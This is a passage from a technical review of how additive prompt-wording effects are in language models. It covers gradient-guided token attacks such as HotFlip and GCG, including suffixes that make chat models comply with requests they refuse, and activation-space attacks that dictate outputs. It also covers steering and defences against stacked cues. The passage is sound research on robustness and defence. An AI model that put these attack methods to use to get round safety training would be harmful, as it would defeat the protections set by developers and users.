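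A low R² doesn't protect a model either. At 0.38, the value for short HotpotQA texts, the additive part still has 62% of the total standard deviation. Someone who knew only the separate effects could still change the output by about 62% of the range that exact addition would give, unless the interactions happened to reduce the change. Someone who also knew the interactions could do better. Butler and colleagues used both to choose which words, sentences or image patches to delete, and these deletions changed the models' outputs over 20% more than those chosen from separate effects alone.

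## Attacks that search over tokens or internal activations

Someone with a copy of a model can compute its gradients, as the fast gradient sign method does for images, and use them to guess which changes to a prompt will have the most effect. This relies on the gradients being accurate and doesn't require the effects of separate wording choices to add up.

### Scoring a replacement with a gradient

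An attack of this kind needs a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. Let e_old be the embedding (the input vector) of the token now at some position, e_new the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at that position. The first-order approximation is

change in loss ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

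Scoring replacements this way takes little compute. One backward pass through the model gives g at every position, and a matrix multiplication then gives the estimate for every token in the vocabulary. For a 20-token passage and Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, that covers about three million replacements, each of which would otherwise need its own run of the model.

Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced this estimate in 2018 in HotFlip. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes how later methods adapted it. HotFlip considered only the token with the best score at each step. A successor, AutoPrompt, ran the model on each of several tokens with good scores. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, works similarly. It picks a random position in the prompt, draws a batch of replacements from the tokens with the best scores, runs the model on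 every resulting prompt, keeps the best one and repeats. Zou and colleagues used it to find suffixes that make chat models comply with requests they normally refuse, and other researchers have since tested defences on such suffixes.

GCG measures the true loss of every candidate before keeping one, so its success is weak evidence that its gradient estimate is accurate. If one replacement in fifty lowered the loss, a batch of 64 random replacements would contain at least one improvement 73% of the time. Checking the estimate requires comparing it with the measured changes in loss.

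### How well the gradient ranks replacements

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) made this comparison in *ADAPT*. They wanted prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, rather than prompts that attack its answers. A sparse autoencoder had identified the features. For each of 50 features, they took the most and least successful of six GCG runs and went back through the prompts in each run. At each prompt, they generated 64 replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient scores and another 64 from tokens to which the model gave a high probability. They then recorded which replacements raised the feature's activation and how the gradient had ranked them.

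Among the replacements chosen by gradient, the improvements were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 ranks. If the estimate were accurate, most of them would have come from the top ranks. The top ranks did account for a disproportionate share of the total gain. So the gradient hardly helped to predict which of these tokens would work, but it did occasionally pick out an unusually good one.

The replacements chosen by the model's own probabilities showed the opposite kind of error. The gradient ranked many of the improvements among them well, but ranked a second cluster of improvements at the very bottom. This cluster was mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which the gradient systematically undervalued.

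The even spread is weaker evidence against the gradient than it seems, because Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and the 1,024 in the first comparison were all in the top 0.4% by gradient. When Cardoso and colleagues drew replacements at random from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among the better-ranked ones. The gradient can apparently separate promising groups of tokens from unpromising ones without being able to order the tokens within a promising group. The task was also unusually hard for a gradient, since some features respond to a single token, and the gradient may not point towards that token until it is in the prompt. The log-odds of an answer may well vary more smoothly.

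A broader comparison on 486 features supports the same conclusion. GCG reached a higher activation than BEAST on only 56.4% of them, although BEAST uses no gradients and only extends the prompt with likely tokens. GCG did better on features in the early layers, and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. We would expect this if gradients become less reliable as more nonlinear layers separate the input from the target, but features in late layers also differ in kind, and the two searches spent their computing time differently. GCG was also erratic. When Cardoso and colleagues started it several times from the same prompt, the best and worst final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation known from ordinary text.

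Wu and colleagues attribute the inaccuracy to the distance between tokens. For a smooth function, the leading error of a first-order approximation is

½ · (curvature along the step) · (length of the step)²

If a replacement token is twice as far from the original, the estimated effect doubles but the error in the estimate quadruples. An attacker working on an image can shrink the change to each pixel until the error is negligible and compensate by changing more pixels, but an attacker replacing tokens can't shrink the step because the distance between two tokens is fixed.

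They used this idea to search for glitch tokens, which are tokens learned so badly in training that a model can't repeat them. Their method applies the gradient estimate only to the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token, then checks the best eight by running the model. Across ten models, an average of 612 of its first 1,000 guesses were glitch tokens, about 10% more than the best earlier method found. The explanation is mathematically sound, but this result doesn't test it well because the earlier methods looked for patterns in the embeddings and didn't use gradients.

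### Poor gradients and additive effects

Gradient estimates of token replacements are therefore weak, at least in the one setting where researchers have compared them with measured effects. This doesn't conflict with the evidence that the effects of wording choices mostly add. Take an invented case with two slots:

| Change to the prompt | Predicted from the gradient (nats) | Measured (nats) |
|---|---|---|
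| "walked" becomes "strolled" | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| "morning" becomes "dawn" | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| both | +0.3 | −0.1 |

The gradient's estimate of the effect has the wrong sign for the first change and is a third of the correct size for the second, but the measured effects add exactly.

GCG can't test additivity either. It changes one token at a time and computes a new gradient after each change, so it never predicts the joint effect of two replacements from their separate effects. It would work just as well on a model with strong interactions. A poor gradient mainly slows an attacker down, since Boix-Adsera and Tessler found their extreme prompts without gradients.

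Unlike the stacked paraphrases, GCG's prompts are usually gibberish that mixes languages, scripts, punctuation and fragments of words, according to Cardoso and colleagues. When the team penalised improbable text, GCG reached lower activations, and stronger penalties lowered them further. A perturbation budget that only counts replaced tokens would treat such gibberish and a harmless rewording alike.

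### Changing the vectors directly

An attacker who can alter the vectors inside the model isn't limited to existing tokens. Someone who can only type usually can't do this, but some systems turn images into vectors and insert them between the vectors of the text, and some retrieval systems do the same with documents. Whoever supplies the image or document then has some control over the activations.

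Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how much of a model's output such control can determine. For each experiment, he filled a prompt with random tokens and picked a random sequence of t tokens as the target. He then used gradient descent to find numbers to add to the embeddings of the first a tokens so that the model would continue the prompt with the target. The score was the share of target tokens that the model ranked first. It was near 100% for short targets and fell towards zero for long ones. Fort defined t_max as the target length at which the score crossed 50%.

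His central finding is that t_max grows in proportion to the number of attacked tokens:

t_max = κ · a

The constant κ is the attack multiplier, the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate by controlling one input token's vector. To test the law below a = 1, Fort looked for a single perturbation that forced n different prompts to continue with n different targets. The perturbation must then dictate n times as many output tokens, so the law becomes t_max = κ·a/n. The results for Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, follow this law closely.

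| Attacked tokens (a) | Simultaneous targets (n) | t_max | t_max · n / a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16.8 | 134 |
| 1 | 4 | 33.9 | 136 |
| 1 | 2 | 70.6 | 141 |
| 1 | 1 | 124.2 | 124 |
| 2 | 1 | 261.7 | 131 |
| 4 | 1 | 510.5 | 128 |
| 8 | 1 | 910.2 | 114 |

The last column would be constant if the law were exact, but it varies by about 20% while a/n changes by a factor of 64. Fort's paper gives κ as 128 for this model in its summary and 119 in a separate fit.

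Under a variant of the law, t_max shrinks in proportion when an attacker controls only a fraction of the numbers in each vector. In one demonstration, altering 25 of the 1,024 numbers for a single token made a model complete a sum with the word "turtle", and altering all 1,024 made it output a 40-token poem. In Pythia-70M, separating the attacked token from the output by up to about 100 tokens did not weaken the attack. Beyond that, its strength declined with the logarithm of the distance.

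### Counting bits

To compare models, Fort converted both sides of the attack into bits. A token's vector consists of d numbers, each stored with p = 16 bits, so an attacker who controls it has d·p bits to set. Specifying one output token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits. The attack resistance χ is the number of input bits spent for each output bit that the attacker controls:

χ = d·p / (κ · log₂V)

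For Pythia-70M, d is 512 and V is 50,304, so one vector holds 8,192 bits and one output token holds 15.6 bits. With κ = 24.2, the attacker determines about 378 output bits, so χ is 8,192/378, or about 21.7.

| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Attack multiplier (κ) | Attack resistance (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
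| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 29 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |

Fort theorizes that attacks succeed when the space of inputs the attacker controls is large compared with the space of outputs. If χ were the same for every model, κ would be proportional to d. Among the Pythia models, χ stays between 15 and 25 although their parameter counts differ by a factor of 40. But the pattern is looser than the word "law" suggests. Pythia-2.8B has longer vectors than Pythia-1.4B but a lower multiplier, and Phi-1 has vectors of the same length as Pythia-1.4B but only a third of its multiplier.

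The theory also predicts how much weaker an attack becomes if the attacker can only replace tokens. Choosing one token from the vocabulary supplies log₂V bits instead of d·p. For Pythia-70M, the multiplier should therefore fall to

log₂V / (d·p) = 15.6 / 8,192 ≈ 0.002

of its value for activations. To check this, Fort took prompts of 40 random tokens and replaced tokens from the start, one position at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each position. Forcing one particular output token took 11.7 replacements, forcing two took 16.7 and forcing four took 33.4. A weighted average of these results gives a multiplier of 0.12, or about 8 input tokens for each output token. The measured ratio is thus 0.12/24.2, or 0.005.

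So replacing tokens was about 200 times weaker than changing activations, while the theory predicted about 500 times. Fort considers this a good match for such a simple theory, and a factor of 2.6 is impressively close for such different attacks. But the prediction depends on how many of the 16 bits in each number the model can use, which nobody knows. If it could use about 6, the prediction would match the result. Fort suspects that some of the bits are wasted. He adds that models are trained to read tokens, not arbitrary vectors, which would also make each bit of token choice more effective.

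### What the scaling law leaves open

The word "linear" in this law describes the relationship between the number of tokens attacked and the number of tokens controlled, not how the model responds to any particular change. A nonlinear system can obey the same law. For example, suppose a machine looks up its output in a table of random entries. An attacker who controls b input bits can choose among 2^b inputs, and one of them will probably produce any given output of up to about b bits. Much longer outputs are almost always out of reach. The longest output the attacker can dictate is therefore proportional to the number of input bits they control, even though the effects of separate input changes don't add.

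With the lookup table, an attacker would have to try every input, whereas Fort found his perturbations in a few hundred steps of gradient descent. This shows the models are smooth enough for gradients to help an attacker who takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, but it isn't evidence that the models are linear.

Fort also did not limit the size of the perturbations. In the "turtle" example, one number changed by more than 8. Goodfellow and colleagues' derivation concerns changes that are each too small to matter on their own, and an unrestricted change to a vector is more like replacing a word than adjusting a pixel by 1/255.

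The figures are hard to apply to ordinary questions because the targets were random sequences of tokens. A model has no tendency to produce such a sequence, so forcing it to do so is much harder than switching its answer between "yes" and "no". On the other hand, all the models had 2.8 billion parameters or fewer, and none had been through the safety training of a modern chat model.

The templates from the stacking experiments show the limits of counting bits. Choosing among ten paraphrases for each of twenty sentences provides 20 × log₂10, or 66 bits. Token replacement in Pythia-70M took 8.3 input bits for each output bit. At that rate, the paraphrases would determine 8 bits of output, and even the metadata block's 31 bits would be more than enough to determine a yes-or-no answer, which takes only one. Yet paraphrases, typos and metadata often failed to change the more likely answer. The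 calculation extrapolates from a tiny model with a free choice of tokens, but it also omits how much each change affects the answer. Ten paraphrases supply the same number of bits whether they shift the log-odds by 2 nats or by 0.02.

### A different linear map for every prompt

Some research appears to show that language models are linear around any given prompt. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) constructed a separate set of matrices for each prompt, with one matrix per token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's final output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. This worked for versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, with up to 70 billion parameters.

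The method freezes every part of the calculation that makes the model nonlinear. A normalisation step divides a vector by a measure of its size, so Golden computes that divisor for the given prompt and then treats it as a constant. He does the same with the attention weights and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. The remaining calculation uses only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers.

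For example, the Swish function is x · sigmoid(x). At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881, so Swish gives 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid at 0.881 turns Swish into the linear function 0.881 · x, which gives the same value at x = 2.

| x | Swish | Frozen version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.64 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −1.76 |

Swish and its frozen version agree only at the point where the sigmoid was frozen. Their slopes differ even there, at 1.09 for Swish and 0.88 for the frozen version, so the frozen version mispredicts the effect of a tiny change. Golden states that the same holds for whole models. The matrices reproduce the output at one exact prompt but not at nearby prompts, and every new prompt needs new matrices.

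For any nonzero input and any output, some matrix turns the input into the output, so such a match is not remarkable in itself. Golden's matrices are interesting because they come from the model's own computation and have a simple structure. A few directions account for most of each matrix's effect, and many of those directions correspond to recognisable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", these include words that the model might produce next, such as "most". The matrices are therefore useful for interpreting a model, but they can't predict how a paraphrase would change its output, because a paraphrase changes the quantities that the method freezes.

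### How far steering stays linear

Steering is a more direct test, because researchers can add the same vector at any strength and measure how the output changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bigelow and colleagues found that log-odds changed linearly with steering strength up to about 3 times the steering vector in either direction for narcissism and similar traits, but only up to about 1.5 times for two personas based on moral nihilism. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini.

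Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, followed the curve further on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared the probabilities of two complete answers, one that expressed a trait and one that expressed its opposite. The log-odds were roughly linear for small strengths, then passed through a transitional region, and finally levelled off. The researchers got curves of the same shape when they changed the model's weights instead of its activations. They describe the curves with the formula

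log-odds = (α·m + β) · D(m) + b

where m is the strength, α, β and b are constants, and D(m) is a factor that is close to 1 for small m and shrinks as steering pushes the activations away from the region that the model encountered in training. The formula fitted most of their data with an R² above 0.95. This is evidence for the overall shape and not for a straight line, because the factor D is there to bend the line. D also has six constants of its own, three for each direction of steering, and a smooth curve with nine adjustable constants can fit many shapes. The loss of coherence is more telling. The probability of a sensible, relevant answer was highest near m = 0 and fell as the strength increased, so a model steered far beyond the linear region is often no longer answering the question.

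*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that the curve must eventually flatten in a standard transformer. Just before the model computes its scores, it normalises the final vector to a standard size. If the added vector is much longer than everything else in the sum, normalisation removes the extra length and leaves only its direction. The scores then approach fixed values that depend on the steering vector and not on the prompt. At very high strength, models steered towards "joy" favoured words such as "happiness" and "laughter" as the next token.

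They also prove that the probability of a single token often rises to a peak and then falls as steering gets stronger, and they observe this in experiments on eleven models. This can happen even when every score is exactly linear in the strength, as in the simplified model their proof uses. The next table shows an example with three tokens whose scores are 0, m and 2m − 4.

| Strength (m) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Probability of B | Log-odds of B against A |
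|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 79% | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 12% | 6 |

B gains steadily on A throughout, but C starts far behind and grows faster, eventually taking most of the probability from both. A plot of B's probability alone would show the effect reversing, even though the log-odds of any two tokens follow a straight line.

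### Single prompts and single directions

Averages over many prompts can make steering look more linear than it is on any one of them. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests on individual inputs for eight models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters. The post derives a radius within which the response should stay roughly linear, using three properties of the loss along the steering direction: its slope g, its curvature c and its third derivative k. For a tolerance τ, the radius r is the strength at which the curved terms reach a fraction τ of the linear one:

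½·|c|·r + ⅙·|k|·r² = τ·|g|

The predicted and measured radii had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.80, depending on the model, and both radii were usually small. The experiments covered 43 combinations of model, layer and direction-finding method. In the median combination, the response failed the linearity test on 92% of inputs when the vector was added once at full length. A related test relied on attribution patching, which uses the gradient to estimate the effect of changing an activation without changing it. The estimates captured only 23% to 47% of the real effect.

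The straight lines that Bigelow and colleagues found were averages over many questions, which may explain why these figures seem to contradict them. If each question's curve bends at a different strength, the average can look almost straight. The steering vectors were also different, so "full length" need not mean the same step size.

As with the deletion tests on HotpotQA and DROP, the scale of measurement may also matter, because the post measures the loss (a negative log-probability) instead of the log-odds. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of the correct token linearly from +2 to −2. The loss rises by 2.0 nats, but its slope at the starting point predicts a rise of only 0.48, or 24% of the actual rise. Some of the reported failures could therefore come from the curvature of the loss rather than the model's internal response. Repeating the tests with log-odds would show how many.

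How far linearity holds also depends heavily on direction. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) estimated how sharply the loss curves as the steering vector changes in different directions. They tested four behaviours in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at three layers of each model. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature they found to the smallest, ranged from 50 for positive sentiment in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B to 3,727 for a measure of sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. These estimates are rough, since each came from 12 prompts and 40 approximate directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. The loss again contributes some curvature of its own.

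If we ignore the third derivative and set the tolerance at one half, the formula for the radius reduces to r = |g|/|c|. If two directions have the same slope g but their curvatures c differ fiftyfold, the linear approximation holds fifty times as far along the less curved one. A small change to a steering vector along a sharply curved direction can therefore take it out of the linear range, while a much larger change along a less curved one may not. A paraphrase also moves the activations, in a direction that depends on its words and on the rest of the prompt. Checking whether that move stays within the linear range requires measuring its length and the curvature along it, and these steering experiments measured neither for paraphrases.

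## Random typos and rewordings, and attempts to make models ignore them

Most typos and odd phrasings in real prompts come from people who aren't trying to influence the answer. If L such changes have independent effects that average zero, the effects largely cancel, as with random pixel changes. Their total is typically about s√L in size, where s is the standard deviation of each effect in nats. If the effects instead average μ, the total also shifts by μL, which is larger than s√L once L exceeds (s/μ)².

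Suppose s is 0.16 nats, roughly the value in the earlier example of twenty paraphrased sentences, and μ is 0.05.

| Number of changes | Shared shift (nats) | Typical scatter (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

The average effect of typos is plausibly nonzero, because a typo always moves a text away from its usual spelling, whereas random noise is as likely to brighten a pixel as to darken it. The standard deviation across random prompts doesn't reveal this shift, because all the prompts contain similar numbers of typos and so shift by similar amounts. Detecting it requires a comparison with clean text.

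### Six kinds of random change

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *How Perturbations Propagate*, using 300 Wikipedia passages, four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They measured the loss, the average negative log-probability of each token. The smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.92 nats on clean text. The next table shows how much each kind of change added.

| Random change | 5% changed | 30% changed | 50% changed |
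|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 2.18 | 3.30 | 2.82 |
| Keyboard typos | 1.99 | 3.28 | 3.05 |
| Tokens | 0.89 | 4.65 | 6.32 |
| Words | 0.76 | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Token order | 0.46 | 2.10 | 3.01 |
| Synonyms | 0.30 | 1.51 | 2.15 |

Using six times as many synonyms added about five times as much loss, which is much closer to proportional growth than to the 2.4-fold increase expected from square-root growth. However, the loss includes the improbability of the altered words themselves, so part of it would grow in proportion to the number of altered words even if the model predicted the rest of the text as well as before. The first two rows are also hard to compare with the others, because changing 5% of characters alters about 23% of five-letter words.

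Chan and colleagues then compared random tokens with tokens chosen by a HotFlip-style attack at the same positions. The chosen tokens did more damage in all six models. In the smallest GPT-2, they raised the loss by 1.46 nats at the 5% rate, compared with 0.89 for random tokens. That is only 1.6 times as much, whereas the best paraphrases should move an answer about seven times as far as typical random ones. The smaller ratio makes sense if almost any random token raises the loss, because the effects of random changes then already add up, and an attacker can only make each effect larger.

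Typos and random characters altered GPT-2's activations the most, and shuffling altered them relatively little, partly because a typo can change the number of tokens and shift everything after it. To find which parts of the model were involved, Chan and colleagues restored the clean activations of one attention head at a time. Restoring heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to generally recovered more of the lost performance, with a correlation of 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. Copying heads may therefore help spread the damage, but the researchers caution that a correlation doesn't establish this.

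### How much prompt format matters

The best-known figures on prompt format come from older models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Sclar and colleagues found LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. For GPT-3.5, the median difference across 53 tasks was 6.4 points.

Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. A program that looks for "Answer: B" may mark "The answer is B" as wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found much less variation between prompts when a language model graded the answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 responses from four models and found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could extract the answer, although some models were much more sensitive than others. This problem doesn't affect the stacking experiments on open models, where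 the researchers read the log-odds directly.

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) used several methods to train four Llama and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, then tested them on 11 datasets of unfamiliar tasks with multiple prompt templates for each. A gap of 40% to 57% of performance remained between the best and worst templates, whatever the training method. Their main score measures word overlap with the expected answer, so some of this gap may reflect how the models phrased their answers.

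No template was simply better than the rest. In a related thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) attributed 54% of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between phrasing and example. This doesn't necessarily conflict with additive effects in log-odds, because the same shift in log-odds changes the top answer only on questions where the model was nearly undecided.

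More capable models seem less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues studied 132,000 prompt variants in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* and found that higher average performance was associated with lower variance. Some of that relationship is arithmetic, since a model that is almost always right has little room to vary.

### Perturbation-induced bias

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, call the shared shift perturbation-induced bias. Let M(x) be any number that the model computes from an input x, such as an answer's score, and let δ be a random perturbation. The bias at x is

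bias(x) = average over δ of [M(x + δ) − M(x)]

If M is linear and the perturbations average zero, the bias is zero. If M is curved, there can be a bias even when the perturbations average zero. For example, suppose M squares its input and a perturbation changes 3 to 2 or 4 with equal probability. The output is then 4 or 16, which average 10 instead of the original 9.

Let C be the largest bias, ignoring its sign, on any of m prompts, and let V be the largest variance of the shift. If each prompt receives one random perturbation, then with probability at least 1 − φ every shift is smaller than

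C + √(V·m/φ)

Making the model less variable reduces only the second term, so a model that varies very little can still be unreliable if C is large. The formula is very loose because it holds for any distribution with that variance. With a standard deviation of 0.7 nats, 70 prompts and φ = 5%, the second term alone is 26 nats.

To correct the bias, Zhou and colleagues subtract an estimate of it from each answer's score:

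M*(x) = M(x) − b(x)

They ran each model on clean prompts and on randomly perturbed copies, recorded how much the scores changed, and fitted a ridge regression that predicts the change from the model's final activations. Fitting it doesn't require correct answers, and it can be merged into the model's last layer, so it adds almost no computation. They also tried subtracting a constant, but found one that improved both accuracy and stability on the training data for only 7 of 23 combinations of model, two-choice task and type of perturbation.

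The main tests used 200 questions per task and 200 perturbed versions of each question. Format changes altered separators and numbering, for instance by turning "Option 1:" into "Option i." Text changes added invisible characters, markup or keyboard typos.

| Model | Change | Accuracy lost | Share of loss recovered | Effect on clean accuracy | Certified questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Format | 26% | 20% | −5% | 8% → 17% |
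| Olmo-3-7B | Format | 17% | 68% | −4% | 9% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | Format | 18% | 93% | −3% | 9% → 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 21% | 66% | −16% | 21% → 30% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Text | 27% | 51% | −13% | 9% → 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | Text | 3% | 55% | −1% | 32% → 64% |

The 20% for Llama is low because of one task where format changes did little damage and the correction made things worse. On the other five tasks, the correction recovered 58% on average.

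The accuracy losses overstate the typical damage, because the researchers kept only tasks where the model did well on clean prompts and perturbations lowered its accuracy by more than 1%. They also list Llama's results for 24 tasks, including some that this rule excludes. Format changes raised accuracy on 8 of the 24, and the median change was a loss of about 2.6 percentage points.

The correction also changes the scores for clean prompts. For Llama with text changes, it raised accuracy on perturbed prompts by an average of 11 points but lowered it on clean ones by 13. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if more than about 55% of prompts contained such changes.

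"Certified" has a weaker meaning here than for adversarial attacks. A question counts as certified if the method guarantees a correct answer for at least 90% of its random perturbations, so the model may still answer incorrectly on the worst ones.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a version for generated text, which corrects one direction in the activations of a chosen layer. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, text changes lowered Qwen's score by 34 points. Correcting an early layer recovered 63% to 69% of the loss, while correcting layer 32 made the score worse.

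Subtracting a constant would achieve little against deliberately stacked cues, because it moves the two extreme prompts equally and leaves the distance between them unchanged. A correction that depends on the activations could shrink that distance, but Zhou and colleagues fitted and tested theirs only on random changes.

### Standardising, paraphrasing and averaging

Boix-Adsera and Tessler propose four defences against stacked cues: standardising the input, paraphrasing it at random, averaging over paraphrases, and training the model to ignore irrelevant features. They tested none of them, but the additive model predicts what each could remove.

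A spelling corrector that turned every typo variant into the same clean sentence would remove all of the typos' effect, whether they were random or chosen. If it corrected a random 90% of typos, the 5.4-nat range that typos produced in Qwen2.5-7B would shrink to about 0.5 nats. But an attacker would favour typos that the corrector misses. For example, *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates text perturbations, can remove the apostrophe from "it's", which leaves the valid word "its". Spelling correction also can't remove cues made of correctly spelled paraphrases or animal names.

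Random paraphrasing would replace each chosen wording with a new one. If the best version of the twenty-sentence story is 5 nats above the average, independent new wordings would bring it back to the average, give or take 0.7 nats. But a paraphrase depends on the original and may keep its tone or unusual words. If each new sentence kept 20% of the old one's effect, one of the 5 nats would remain. A list of animals would keep nearly all of its effect, because a faithful paraphrase has to name the same animals.

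Averaging the log-odds over 25 independent paraphrases would reduce the scatter from 0.7 to 0.14 nats, but it would leave the one nat of bias that all the paraphrases share. *Mind Your Format* (2024) tested averaging across prompt templates and found that it made accuracy less dependent on the template, though it requires running the model once per template. Some voting schemes also have a proof of robustness. But Zhou and colleagues point out that a model that does badly on perturbed inputs will also do badly when its answers to them are averaged.

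In one version of calibration that Sadrieh describes, a developer gives the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", measures its preference for each answer and adjusts later answers to offset that preference. This can remove a preference that the model has on every prompt, but it doesn't correct a shift caused by cues in one prompt unless the empty input contains the same cues.

### Rewording the text around an animal list

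Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested whether rewording the rest of a prompt disrupts its cues. Their original prompt began with the phrase "Your favorite things are", followed by ten animals and the question about 5 or 7. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote 15 alternatives to the introductory phrase, some of which moved the list away from the question. The researchers then ran the same 1,000 random lists with each of the 16 wordings on a Llama model and a Qwen model.

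They estimated each animal's effect as the difference in average log-odds between lists with and without it, then added up the effects for each list. Plotting the measured log-odds against these sums gave nearly parallel lines for the different wordings. The slopes were 0.44 to 0.46 for Qwen and 0.44 to 0.48 for Llama, but the lines had quite different heights. In the additive model, the new wordings changed the constant and left the animals' effects the same.

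The similar slopes are good evidence that the animal effects stayed the same only if the researchers used one set of effects for all 16 wordings, as their notation suggests. If they estimated the effects separately for each wording, the slopes would be little evidence of this.

An attacker may therefore not need to know the exact text that will surround a list. But the test left the animals unchanged, so it doesn't show that paraphrasing fails as a defence against stacked wording. To test that defence, one could paraphrase the chosen sentences of the walking story and measure how much of the 22.5-nat range remained.

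### Training for consistent answers

Training can remove the combined shift from several cues only by weakening the cues' individual effects. Halving every effect would halve both the range between the extreme prompts and the random scatter.

The simplest approach is to train on several phrasings of each task. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's experiments, this raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on its worst template from 0.21 to 0.36 when each training batch used a single template. But when Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared robustness methods on eight models and 52 tasks in *When Punctuation Matters*, fine-tuning on varied prompts gave no consistent improvement, according to Zhou and colleagues.

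More elaborate methods did not reliably beat training on varied phrasings. One method penalises a model when its output probabilities differ between two phrasings of the same question. On tasks like those in training, it gave both Llama models the smallest differences of any method, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. Another method, which makes the internal representations of equivalent prompts more similar, also failed to generalise.

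Different phrasings can also push the model's weights in opposite directions during training. Sadrieh and Štefánik found such conflicts on 57% to 64% of the weights. For each weight, Sadrieh used only the gradients that agreed with the majority direction. In fully fine-tuned models, this nearly halved the variance between phrasings of the same example. If the variance of the log-odds also halved, every effect would shrink to 71% of its size, and a 10-nat range would still be about 7 nats wide.

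Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, examined what models learn when developers train them to ignore hints. They applied four consistency-training methods to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using exam questions with hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Each method trained the model to produce matching output text, activations, attention patterns or answer rates with and without the hint.

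All four training methods made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but correct hints lost about as much influence. On questions that a model got wrong without help, the influence of correct hints fell by between 2 percentage points less and 7 points more than that of wrong hints. Ignoring every hint satisfies all four training objectives, and 80% of the training hints were wrong. Using the correct answers to adjust one method's training targets mostly weakened the training's effect and did not teach the model which hints to trust.

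Each of these hints is explicit and strong, so the results may not carry over to twenty faint wording choices. Ignoring a correct hint also means losing useful information, which isn't a problem with a truly irrelevant story. But the same feature can be irrelevant in one prompt and informative in another. Misspellings should not affect a moral judgement, but they can be good evidence that an email is a scam, and a model trained to ignore them everywhere could get worse at spotting scams.

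The training's effect also depended on where the hint appeared. Every hint in training came before the question, and when Gupta and colleagues moved the hints to the end of the prompt, the methods that matched activations and attention patterns reduced how often the models followed wrong hints by less than a tenth. Training one method with hints in four positions made it work for hints at the end too, but in Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the start. The remaining errors fell by 60% to 91% when a few attention heads known to carry hints were reset to the values they have without the hint, compared with at most 12% when random heads were reset. The training had weakened the hints' influence without removing the path they took through the model.

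## Certificates computed from the model's own sensitivity

Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues can reduce their average effect, but it sets no limit on how much the worst prompt can change the output. One way to get such a limit is to calculate, from the model's weights, the largest change a single edit could cause.

### Dividing the margin by the largest effect of an edit

Let g be the margin, which for a yes-or-no question is the log-odds of the chosen answer. Let K be the most that one edit can change the margin in any text. If someone makes k edits one after another, the margin falls by at most K each time, so it is still at least g − k·K at the end. The answer therefore can't change as long as

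k < g / K

K is a Lipschitz constant, with distance measured in edits. If the margin is 3 nats and K is 0.5, any five edits are safe, but six might reduce the margin to zero.

K limits the effect of a single edit on any text, including text that has already been edited. The argument therefore holds even if the effects of edits don't add, for example because one edit makes the next one stronger. The certificate allows for the worst case, in which every edit has the largest possible effect and all of them push the margin the same way. If the six edits pushed in random directions instead, they would typically move the margin by only about 1.2 nats.

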